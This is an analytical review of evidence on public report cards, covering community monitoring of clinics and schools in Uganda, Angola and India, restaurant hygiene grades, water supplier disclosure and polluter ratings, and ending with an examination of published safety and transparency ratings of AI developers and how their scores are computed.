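The share of people who reported a problem with the project to the Inspectorate was about 14 points higher with training alone, 16 points higher with the card alone and 23 points higher with both. The group with both complained most and gained the most cattle, as one would expect if pressure worked. But the other two groups also complained much more, without clearly gaining any cattle. The paper's averages for complaints are hard to reconcile with each other, so the size of these increases is uncertain.

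### Home visits and parents' meetings in Angola

In *Mobilizing Parents at Home and at School*, Di Maro, Leeffers and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 126 primary schools in the province of Kwanza Sul to information, meetings, both or neither. They took the information to people's homes, which separated its effect from that of the meetings more cleanly.

In the information programme, fieldworkers visited parents in up to eight rounds. They explained a card that compared the local school with the provincial average on test results, teacher presence, management and facilities. The card showed good results in green and bad ones in red. They also went through a comic that encouraged parents to help with homework, set clear rules at home and talk to teachers. The visits reached around 60% of parents.

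In the meetings programme, facilitators invited parents to up to eight meetings, about a month apart, and gave them no data. About 53 parents came to each meeting to discuss the school's problems and agree on a plan. Schools with both programmes had the visits as well as the meetings, and each meeting began with the report card.

The researchers measured the results eight to 12 months after the programmes ended. Information alone raised parents' involvement at home by 0.27 standard deviations but had no robust effect on their dealings with the school. Meetings alone had no effect at home but raised participation in bodies such as parents' committees and school boards by 0.70 standard deviations, although that result was borderline after a correction for the number of outcomes tested (adjusted p = 0.059).

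In schools with both programmes, parents did more at home and at school, and only those schools visibly improved. Their scores rose by 0.67 standard deviations on safety (such as fences and guards) and by 0.62 on teaching materials. But teachers were no more likely to be present during unannounced visits, and pupils did no better in Portuguese or mathematics.

In the Ugandan clinics, residents who had seen a report card made different plans from those who had not. J-PAL's *The Power of Information in Community Monitoring* therefore called performance information the key to that programme's success. The Angolan parents, however, discussed much the same problems and solutions whether or not they had seen a card. A card's value may depend on how much users can already see. A parent can see a broken desk or a missing fence without any data, but a patient who visits a clinic twice a year can't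 know how often the nurse is absent.

Di Maro and colleagues think the combined programme may have done better because it was more intensive and reached more parents. If so, extra meetings might have worked as well as adding the card. They also suspect that the comic, rather than the card, changed what parents did at home, because only the comic covered the habits that improved.

Parents may also have made some of the improvements themselves. In about half of the schools with meetings, parents discussed contributing money or labour for things such as doors, locks, guards and cleaning. But these contributions can't fully explain the improvements, because parents without the card discussed contributing just as often and their schools did not clearly improve.

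The meetings did make parents more willing to punish a bad teacher, at least in a game. In 42 schools, the researchers gave teachers money that they could share with a group of parents. Each parent then decided how much everyone in the group should pay towards fining a teacher who shared nothing. The average was 118 kwanzas in schools without a programme and 148 in schools with meetings alone. Outside the game, parents could not fine teachers, and teacher attendance stayed the same.

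In a further analysis, fourth-grade test scores rose only in schools that were among the best at the start. In the health trials, by contrast, programmes seemed to help most in the worst-off places. Both patterns come from comparing subgroups after the fact, so neither reliably predicts where a programme will work.

### Letting schools choose the measures

A trial in 100 rural schools in Uganda tested whether it matters who decides what goes on the card. The researchers randomly assigned 30 schools to a standard card, 30 to a card the school community designed and 40 to no programme. *Management and motivation in Ugandan primary schools* (Zeitlin, Bategeka and colleagues, 2011) describes the results, and Abigail Barr and colleagues wrote up the trial again in 2012.

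Schools with either card formed an 11-member committee of teachers, parents, managers, the head teacher and a representative of the pupils. Each term, the members visited the school and each filled in a copy of the card. They then met to agree on a single version and set goals, sent the result to the district education office and discussed it with parents.

The standard card covered subjects such as teacher presence, school finances and security. Committees in the other group started from a nearly blank form and chose their own goals and measures. According to Kabay (2020), the groups differed only in who chose the issues.

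In schools that designed their own cards, pupil absence fell by 8.9% and teacher absence by 13.2%. Test scores rose by about 0.19 standard deviations, which Zeitlin and colleagues equate to moving a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The standard card had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

This result is promising, but it doesn't establish that choosing the measures made the card more effective. Two cards with similar effects could easily produce one significant result and one insignificant one. With 30 schools in each group, the smallest detectable difference between the cards is 0.72 standard deviations of school averages, using the same formula as for the Ugandan clinics. Using earlier test scores would lower that threshold, but the comparison would still miss most differences of a plausible size.

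Zeitlin and colleagues had expected the self-designed card to do better because a school's own measures might fit its problems better, and because designing the card might help teachers and parents to coordinate. Suppose preparing lessons properly takes a teacher 3 units of effort. If parents also supervise homework, the pupils learn enough to give her 5 units of satisfaction, but without the parents' help she gets only 1. Suppose the same numbers apply to parents when they supervise homework.

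If teachers and parents both do their part, each side gains 2 units and has no reason to stop. If neither does, a side that starts alone loses 2 units, so neither starts. A meeting could change this just by convincing each side that the other will do its share. Their agreement may therefore last without penalties, whereas free riding could still undermine an agreement to monitor a clinic.

Self-designed cards have the disadvantage that nobody can use them to compare schools, since each school measures different things. They are not report cards in the usual sense, and nobody can use them to shame a school by ranking it.

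Evidence from India also casts doubt on the value of letting communities choose. Banerjee and colleagues (2010) tested programmes to get villagers more involved in their children's schooling. As Zeitlin and colleagues describe the results, children learned no more when village education committees received information or learned to collect it themselves. A programme that trained volunteers to teach remedial reading classes did better. Those volunteers could help children directly, without first changing what a teacher did.

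Zeitlin and colleagues also cite two programmes that relied mainly on information. In Liberia, publicising reading results and showing teachers how to prepare quarterly report cards had a negligible effect. In India, teachers who received diagnostic feedback on their pupils taught differently when observers were in the room, but their pupils did not learn more.

Wider research on giving parents and school committees more say in running schools has also found few successes. Kabay cites a 2016 review of such programmes in low- and middle-income countries that found 19 estimates of the effect on learning. Five were positive and significant, one was negative and significant, and the other 13 were not distinguishable from zero.

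### Health programmes outside Uganda

Manoj Mohanan and colleagues tested whether information about health services works better when someone organises a response to it. Their trial covered 120 villages in two districts of Uttar Pradesh in northern India. One group of villages received information, another received information and facilitators, and a third received neither. The trial's registration is *Social Accountability, Information and Networks for Health Care Delivery* (Chandrasekhar, Mohanan and Thirumurthy, 2016).

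According to a copy of the registration, BiotechHunter's *Effect of Social Accountability on Improving Service Delivery and Outcomes*, the facilitators helped residents and the village health committee hold meetings and identify the failings that concerned people most. The programme gave residents' feedback to the elected representatives and the officials at the next level up to whom village health workers reported. Unlike the Ugandan villagers, these residents had an organised way to reach the people who supervised the staff.

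Raffler and colleagues report that in the Indian trial, fewer children died and people used health services more, but treatment was no better. Their summary does not distinguish the two programmes, so it doesn't show whether the facilitators caused the improvements.

Christensen and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in Sierra Leone with a programme modelled on *Power to the People*. Residents used the clinics more and were more satisfied, and fewer children died, but the quality of service did not measurably improve. In a second programme, staff at other clinics competed for awards. When Ebola reached the country in 2014, people near clinics in either programme reported more cases. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to greater trust in the clinics rather than to more infection.

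In both trials, the benefits to children probably came from more people using the service rather than from residents getting staff to work harder. If so, a campaign to bring people into the clinic might achieve as much as one that trains them to monitor it.

Arkedis and colleagues (2021) adapted many of the same ideas for programmes in Indonesia and Tanzania and found no effect on any health outcome in either country.

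The Ugandan government has tried a version that covers public services in general. At public meetings called barazas, officials report on what they have done and residents can challenge them. Mogues, Van Campenhout and colleagues (2023) evaluated these meetings in *The impact of community-based monitoring on public service delivery*. According to *Does bottom-up monitoring improve public services?*, a post about the trial, the meetings often become very emotional. Raffler and colleagues nevertheless list the trial among those with weak effects.

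### Publication and participation compared

The table groups the trials by what they tested. "Publication alone" includes trials in which someone explained the cards to residents but nobody organised the residents to act on the results over time.

| Trial | Publication alone | Participation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugandan clinics, first experiment (Björkman and Svensson) | Not tested | Not tested | More patients; fewer child deaths, though less certainly |
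| Ugandan clinics, second experiment (Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues) | Not tested | No clear benefit, but too small to rule one out | Not tested |
| ACT Health, Uganda (Raffler and colleagues) | Not tested | No health gain | Slightly better treatment; no health gain on average |
| Pakistani village schools (Andrabi and colleagues) | Higher test scores, lower fees | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ugandan livestock projects (Fiala and Premand) | No clear gain in cattle | No clear gain in cattle; fewer animals lost | 0.61 more cattle per household |
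| Angolan schools (Di Maro and colleagues) | Parents did more at home; schools unchanged | More parents on school bodies; schools unchanged | Better facilities; no change in teacher presence or test scores |
| Ugandan schools (Zeitlin and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Self-designed card: less absence, higher test scores. Standard card: no clear gain |
| Indian schools (Banerjee and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | No gain in learning, except where volunteers taught reading |
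| Indian villages (Mohanan and colleagues) | Tested | Not tested | Tested; trial as a whole found more use and fewer child deaths, but no better treatment |
| Sierra Leone clinics (Christensen and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | More use, fewer child deaths; care no better |
| Indonesia and Tanzania (Arkedis and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | No health gain |
| Ugandan barazas (Mogues and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Weak effects |

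Most of the table cells for publication alone are empty, and the trials in the others all did more than publish results. The Pakistani and livestock report cards came with a meeting, and the Angolan card came with repeated visits and a comic.

Only the livestock and Angolan trials report results for all three versions. The combination did best in both, but it also involved the most contact with residents, so neither trial can show whether information and participation strengthen each other or whether more of either would have worked equally well.

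### Why some programmes worked

Many of the clearest gains came where residents could act without waiting for a provider to change. Indian volunteers taught children to read, Angolan parents helped more at home, and families in Sierra Leone took sick children to the clinic. Fiala and Premand think their training may also have put pressure on owners to look after their animals. They also cite Banerjee and colleagues (2018), who mailed Indonesian households information about a government rice programme. Eligible households then received significantly more of the rice. A family that knows what it is entitled to can ask for it without persuading its neighbours to join in.

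Changing staff behaviour was harder. The Ugandan school trial and *Power to the People* found lower staff absence, but the Angolan trial did not, even though parents there had joined committees and boards. Lack of power to fix the problem cannot explain the Angolan result, because teachers can decide to come to work. It could explain other failures, such as not ending drug shortages that begin at the national store. A card is therefore more likely to help if it covers things that someone at the meeting can change.

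Residents' complaints may also need support from someone with power over the provider. The political scientist Jonathan Fox argued in a 2015 review that local information and meetings achieve little by themselves, and that citizens' demands get results when officials are able and willing to enforce them. On this view, the usual programme fails because it asks poor villagers to discipline public employees whom the state doesn't discipline.

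Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Community Monitoring Improve Health Service Delivery in Uganda?* lists several reasons why ACT Health produced so little pressure: residents had few ways to punish health workers, they expected little response from the government, and the country's politics made it hard to organise. The livestock programme, by contrast, came from an agency that could investigate officials. A local newspaper reported that the Inspectorate had arrested one of the programme's officials at the request of a trained community.

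Fiala and Premand also asked local officials beforehand which parts of their district had the worst corruption. In places that more than one official named, households with both the training and the card had 1.19 more cattle than other households (interval 0.39 to 1.98). Elsewhere they had 0.31 more (−0.27 to 0.89). People complained about equally often in both kinds of place, so Fiala and Premand infer that complaints were more effective where corruption was worse. That would make sense if the Inspectorate acted on them. However, the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance (p of about 0.08, based on the published standard errors).

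Enforcement can also work without much help from residents. In a trial of Indonesian road projects that Fiala and Premand cite, Olken (2007) found that more frequent government audits significantly reduced the amount of money that went missing. Meetings at which local leaders accounted for the spending had no effect. The barazas had weak effects even though officials attended, so meeting with officials evidently does not amount to enforcement.

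None of these trials tests Fox's argument directly. Every trained community in the livestock trial could complain to the Inspectorate, so the trial had no group with the same training but no agency to complain to. The road trial shows that audits can reduce theft, but not that they reduce it more when citizens help.

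## Studies of companies rated by governments and outside groups

Private companies usually have more to lose from a bad rating than the clinics and schools in those trials. Their customers can go elsewhere, and a regulator that rates them can often fine them or shut them down.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but from January 1998 they left a card after each inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing the number instead of a letter. Inspectors deducted three points for evidence of cockroaches and five for food at the wrong temperature. Each city in the county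 could decide whether to require restaurants to display the card, and by the end of 1998 about 80% of restaurants were in cities that did.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the inspection results with restaurants' tax records. Where restaurants had to display their grade cards, scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for two changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The grades affected diners' choices more clearly than hospital ratings have usually affected patients' choices, probably because diners see the grade at the door and can walk to another restaurant.

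But higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. After the cards were introduced, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was just short of an A. To check whether hygiene had improved, they looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors do not control. Admissions for illnesses that usually come from food fell by about 20% in Los Angeles, relative to the rest of California and to other digestive disorders.

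Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grades since then. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. The paper also shows that the finding was probably wrong.

### What the reanalysis changed

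Ho and colleagues first reproduced the original estimate, which used data from 1995 to 1999. They then extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California just before the original study period. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

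| | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles starts grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch seem to have been the main cause of the outbreak in Southern California, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the grades appear responsible for a recovery that happened across Southern California.

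As a check, Ho and colleagues reran the original model as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed its grading policy, but the model still estimated a drop of roughly a quarter in foodborne admissions, as it had for Los Angeles.

They also found a mistake in the model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison because clean kitchens should not affect them. A full comparison takes the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles minus the change elsewhere, then subtracts the same difference for the other disorders. But the original equation allowed the two kinds of illness to follow separate trends only in Los Angeles. Everywhere else, it forced them to share one. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the two versions give these approximate percentage changes:

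| | Foodborne, Los Angeles | Foodborne, elsewhere | Other digestive, Los Angeles | Other digestive, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trends everywhere | −19 | −19 | +8 | +9 |
| One shared trend elsewhere | −20 | −5 | +9 | −5 |

The first row gives an effect of (−19 + 19) − (8 − 9) = +1, which is close to zero. The second gives (−20 + 5) − (9 + 5) = −29, a large fall in illness that comes entirely from the shared trend.

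With the rest of California as the comparison and the original five years of data, correcting the equation alone cuts the estimated fall from about 27% to about 18%, which is still statistically significant. The conclusion therefore depends on whether Southern California is the right comparison.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that it had not fallen significantly relative to the rest of southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in that region too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and the decline began in 1994, four years before the grades were introduced.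 A benefit that spread from Los Angeles should have appeared there first and grown as inspectors visited its more than 20,000 restaurants. But the original model estimates an effect of the same size across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998.

The outbreak is the better explanation. A modest benefit from compulsory display is still possible, since the 95% interval for the corrected estimate runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers responded to the grades is unaffected.

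### A randomised trial of restaurant grades

Seattle and the surrounding King County introduced restaurant grades in 2017. In *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020) randomised the order in which four areas received them. They could not randomise individual restaurants because health officials can rarely trace an illness to its source. Of 3,280 complaints that consumers made between 2011 and 2016, laboratory tests linked only 21 to a restaurant in the county.

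For 18 months, a separate team watched how restaurants handled food without grading or reporting on them. The grades had no appreciable effect on food handling, illness or hospital admissions. The ordinary inspectors may have become less likely to record the same practices as serious violations, and the public may have reported suspected food poisoning more often. Every area soon had grades, so the trial measured only short-term effects, but it is much stronger evidence on health than the Los Angeles comparison.

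In King County, as in Los Angeles, scores may have risen partly because inspectors became more generous. Inspectors also score differently from one another. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that these differences made New York's grades unreliable. King County tried to avoid this problem by basing each grade on several inspections and adjusting for how strict inspectors were in each area.

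Where customers see the grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants on the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores there reduced intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst-scoring restaurants reduced intended purchases by a further 9%. Restaurants with a warning were less likely to get a second one, although that could again reflect the inspectors' behavior as well as the restaurants'.

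Restaurants often withhold their grades when publishing is voluntary. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections there led to a grade appearing online, again far fewer than the unravelling argument predicts.

### Water suppliers that report their own violations

Unlike diners, who can avoid a dirty restaurant, households can hardly change their water supplier. In 1996 the US Congress required suppliers to send customers an annual report listing any breaches of drinking-water standards and explaining the possible health effects. The first reports covered 1998. Researchers can use them to test whether having to publish bad results changes suppliers' conduct, though they are not quite report cards because they do not compare suppliers.

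*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project, citing the same study, reports that severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the exercise with national data from 1990 to 2001. The law makes it possible to compare different forms of publication because its demands depend on the number of people a supplier serves:

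| People served | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Provide the report on request |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it, for example in a local newspaper |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Mail it to customers |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and post it online |

Baker and colleagues matched suppliers on either side of each threshold by their characteristics and number of earlier violations, then compared how violations changed once the reports began. Publication reduced health-related violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least four years. Most of the reduction apparently came from a notice in the local paper. Mailing the report or posting it online may have reduced violations a little further, but those results were less robust.

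Losing customers cannot explain this. Half the suppliers were publicly owned, nearly all were monopolies, and a household that switched to bottled water would cut its water use by perhaps 3%. Political pressure from customers also looks unlikely, since the effect did not vary with their income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned about their own performance by preparing the reports. But suppliers already had to test their water and report violations to regulators, so they should have known about most problems. Another explanation may be that managers dislike printing the word "violation" in a report with their organisation's name on it, whoever reads it.

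The main weakness is that suppliers take their own water samples. They could reduce recorded violations by choosing when and where to test, and earlier research in Massachusetts found that some did. Checking this nationally would have meant going through paper records for more than 46,000 systems. Baker and colleagues could test for one other tactic, adding more disinfectant to kill bacteria even though this creates more chemical by-products that may cause cancer, and they found no sign of it.

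### Ratings of polluters

In 1995 Indonesia's environment ministry launched PROPER, a programme that rates factories by colour, from gold for the best through green, blue and red to black for the worst. In the first round the ministry named only the good performers and gave the others some months to improve before it published their ratings. Evaluations by Jorge García and colleagues found that factories with poor records responded most. Owners may have feared for their reputations, but they also had reason to expect another inspection if the ministry rated their factory black.

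Campaign groups have no such powers, but Baker and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Powers and colleagues in which large pulp and paper plants in India reduced their pollution after an outside rating, especially in richer areas. They also cite Delmas and colleagues (2010), who found that American electricity companies moved to cleaner fuels when they had to disclose their fuel mix, and that companies selling mainly to households shifted more. In both cases, firms responded more where local residents or customers were better able to object.

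In a 2010 paper, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied which firms responded when a commercial ratings agency that advises ethical investors began rating many more companies. Firms that received a poor environmental rating later improved more than other firms. The response was greater where improvement was cheap or where a firm had more to gain from it, as in heavily regulated industries. The larger improvement among poorly rated firms resembles the finding from Wales, where league tables had mattered most to schools below the top.

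### When raters disagree

All these studies involve one prominent rater, but large companies now get environmental and social ratings from several agencies. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon showed in 2022 that these agencies often disagree about the same firm. They traced the disagreement to differences in which subjects the agencies cover, how they measure each subject, and how much weight they give it. Differences in measurement explained most of the disagreement, and differences in weight explained very little. Agencies that liked a company overall also tended to score it well on individual subjects, so even the detailed scores partly reflected a general impression.

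When rating agencies disagree, firms gain less from improving. Suppose each agency's score equals a firm's true performance plus the agency's own error. If the errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation *r* between two agencies' scores is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true performance. A sensible investor who sees one score 10 points above average will expect the firm to be only 10 × *r* points better than average. If *r* is 0.5, a firm that improves by 10 points raises the investor's estimate by only 5, so it will spend less on improving.

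In this example, an investor who averages two agencies' scores can expect 2*r*/(1 + *r*) of the difference to be real, which is two-thirds instead of a half. But averaging only reduces random errors. If one agency measures factory emissions and another checks whether the firm has an emissions policy, cleaning up the factory may not change the second score. A firm can also advertise whichever rating is better, and a manager with a bad rating can cite the agency that gave a better one.

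### Technology companies and their published policies

Ranking Digital Rights, a research and advocacy group, has ranked large internet and telephone companies since 2015 on what they publish about privacy and freedom of expression. Its researchers read company policies, such as those on handling government demands for users' data. They have found that many companies published more after being ranked.

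Some of these changes were probably responses to the ranking, since companies could see exactly which disclosures would raise their scores. But there was no comparable group of unranked companies, and new laws required more disclosure in the same years. For example, European data protection rules that took effect in 2018 forced many companies, ranked or not, to rewrite their privacy policies.

It is also much easier for a company to change its policy than its conduct. A company can add a paragraph to its website promising to tell users when the police ask for their data, but keeping that promise takes staff and sometimes a fight with a government. The promise still has some value, because users, journalists and regulators can hold the company to it. But the company's score rises as soon as it publishes the promise. Rankings of AI developers that rely on published policies have the same problem.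 King County's researchers could send their own team into the kitchens to see whether anything had changed, but an outside group usually cannot observe how a technology company handles a request from the police.

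## Report cards on AI developers and what has changed since they began

Outside groups have published report cards on AI developers since 2023. These groups, like Ranking Digital Rights, mostly have to judge a company by what it publishes and how it answers their questions.

### What the cards grade

Some marks are for safety evaluations, which test what harm an AI model could do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might check whether a model can break into a computer network without help. The result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability before scoring it. A model that fails at first may succeed with better tools and more tries, so a developer that tests half-heartedly can make a dangerous model look safe.

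Other marks are for the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which test results trigger which precautions. A framework might state that if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until certain safeguards are in place. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many developers promised to publish a framework.

The cards also grade disclosure, such as whether a developer reveals what data it used to train a model or publishes a whistleblower policy.

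Most of these are measures of process, like the first measures on Hospital Compare. The worst outcomes the cards cover, such as an epidemic started with an AI model's help, have not happened, so graders cannot count them the way New York counted deaths after surgery. They have to assume that developers with better procedures are less likely to cause a disaster. That is plausible, but publishing process measures on Hospital Compare had little effect on deaths.

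### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, first published its report card on AI developers in November 2024. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine developers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains.

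Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then graded the nine developers. They read the evidence for the domains in their own fields and gave each developer one letter grade per domain, weighing the indicators however they thought best. They graded against absolute standards, so every developer could have got an A. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each developer's overall score.

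The number of indicators in each domain is in brackets:

| Developer | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
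| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

"Risk assessment" covers safety evaluations. "Current harms" combines scores on standard safety tests with the developer's record on matters such as privacy, accidents and military work. "Existential safety" covers whether the developer has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

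The scale gives a C+ 2.3 points, a B- 2.7, a D+ 1.3, a B 3.0 and a B+ 3.3. Anthropic's six letters therefore average

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55,

but its published score is 2.66. The difference comes from rounding. The institute averages the exact domain scores but prints only letters, and it seems to round every score down to the letter below. Anthropic's overall 2.66 appears as a C+, for instance, although it is much closer to a B-. Each of Anthropic's letters can therefore hide up to 0.3 or 0.4 of a point, and its six letters would fit any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. The same calculation gives too low a score for all nine developers, as one would expect if the institute always rounds down.

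Small differences in judgement can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the Index lists the company's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Suppose four experts graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C. The domain score would have risen by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, enough for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The 1.34-point gap between Anthropic and Meta is far too wide for one expert's opinion to explain.

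Averaging the domains also gives some indicators much more weight than others. The four indicators on existential safety together count for as much as the ten on information sharing, so each existential safety indicator counts two and a half times as much if experts weigh the indicators within a domain equally. Some of the ten are doubtful measures of safety, such as whether the developer answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A developer can run careful tests and still reject that policy.

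The experts' comments on safety evaluations are more informative than the letter grades. None of the nine developers had tested the model under review in a human uplift trial, which checks whether people can do something harmful better with the model than without it. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its own evaluations. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it acknowledged that the testing finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company for a period.

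The Future of Life Institute says it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies tell it, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It often can't tell whether a developer has poor safeguards or has good ones but doesn't describe them. It also leaves out how well developers protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish enough about it. Nobody outside an AI developer has data comparable to the payroll data that Medicare uses to check nursing homes.

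### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A group of university researchers has graded disclosure since October 2023. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the third edition, which covers 13 developers. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, such as the one behind a chatbot.)

The card consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer makes public, each worth one point. They cover the data, labour and computing power used to build its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers score each answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Developers then see their scores and can correct or add to the evidence, which raised the average score by 9.7 points that year.

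This method relies less on opinion than letter grades do, but it doesn't measure safety. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest total in the card's history, because it answered nearly every question, and a developer that fully described a dangerous model could score just as high.

Only four of the 13 developers had tested their model's risks before releasing it and published the results at release. Only IBM had published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. None had adequately disclosed how many of the questions used to test their model's abilities were also in its training data, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on the questions.

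### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit research group, has rated developers' risk management since 2024. Its first ratings covered everything a developer had published, including research papers. It later rated only safety frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and could gain an advantage from volume alone.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks that developers had published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, measuring them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

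Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. For example, on the criterion for outside audits, the United Arab Emirates company G42 got 90% for committing to an audit every year. Anthropic got 75% because its audits would check only whether it had followed its procedures. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning that it might involve outside experts.

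Total scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could make up much of their shortfall by copying one another. All 12 developers scored zero on promising to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop theirs. The scores also measure whether a developer has made a promise, not whether the promise is adequate. A developer can earn marks for setting a danger threshold so high that no model will reach it in time, or for making a promise it later breaks. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI released its Grok 4 model without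 the usual document describing them. SaferAI was also in the awkward position of rating a framework it had helped to write, G42's, which came third. The paper discloses this.

### How far the cards agree

All three cards grade five of the same developers:

| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, 2025 | SaferAI's framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 34% |
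| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 33% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 2.01 | 41 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 16% |

(The paper on the Transparency Index gives two different totals for both Anthropic and Meta. The ones here match its overall average.)

Anthropic is first and xAI last on all three report cards. Environmental ratings of companies often disagree far more. The report cards' agreement is less impressive because the three groups read many of the same documents. The Future of Life Institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI. If developers' practices generally fall short of their written policies, all three cards will overrate them.

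### Disclosure since 2023

The Transparency Index has the longest record of the three, and its average score appears to show progress followed by a collapse. Its method changed along the way:

| Edition | Developers | Who prepared the evidence | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public information | The original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | The developers | The same 100 | 58 |
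| 2025 | 13 | Seven developers; the researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 |

The rise in 2024 mostly reflected information that had not been public before. On average, developers released new information on 16.6 of the 100 questions, and every developer graded in both years released some. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Other answers were less valuable, such as confirming that the company had not paid people to create training data.

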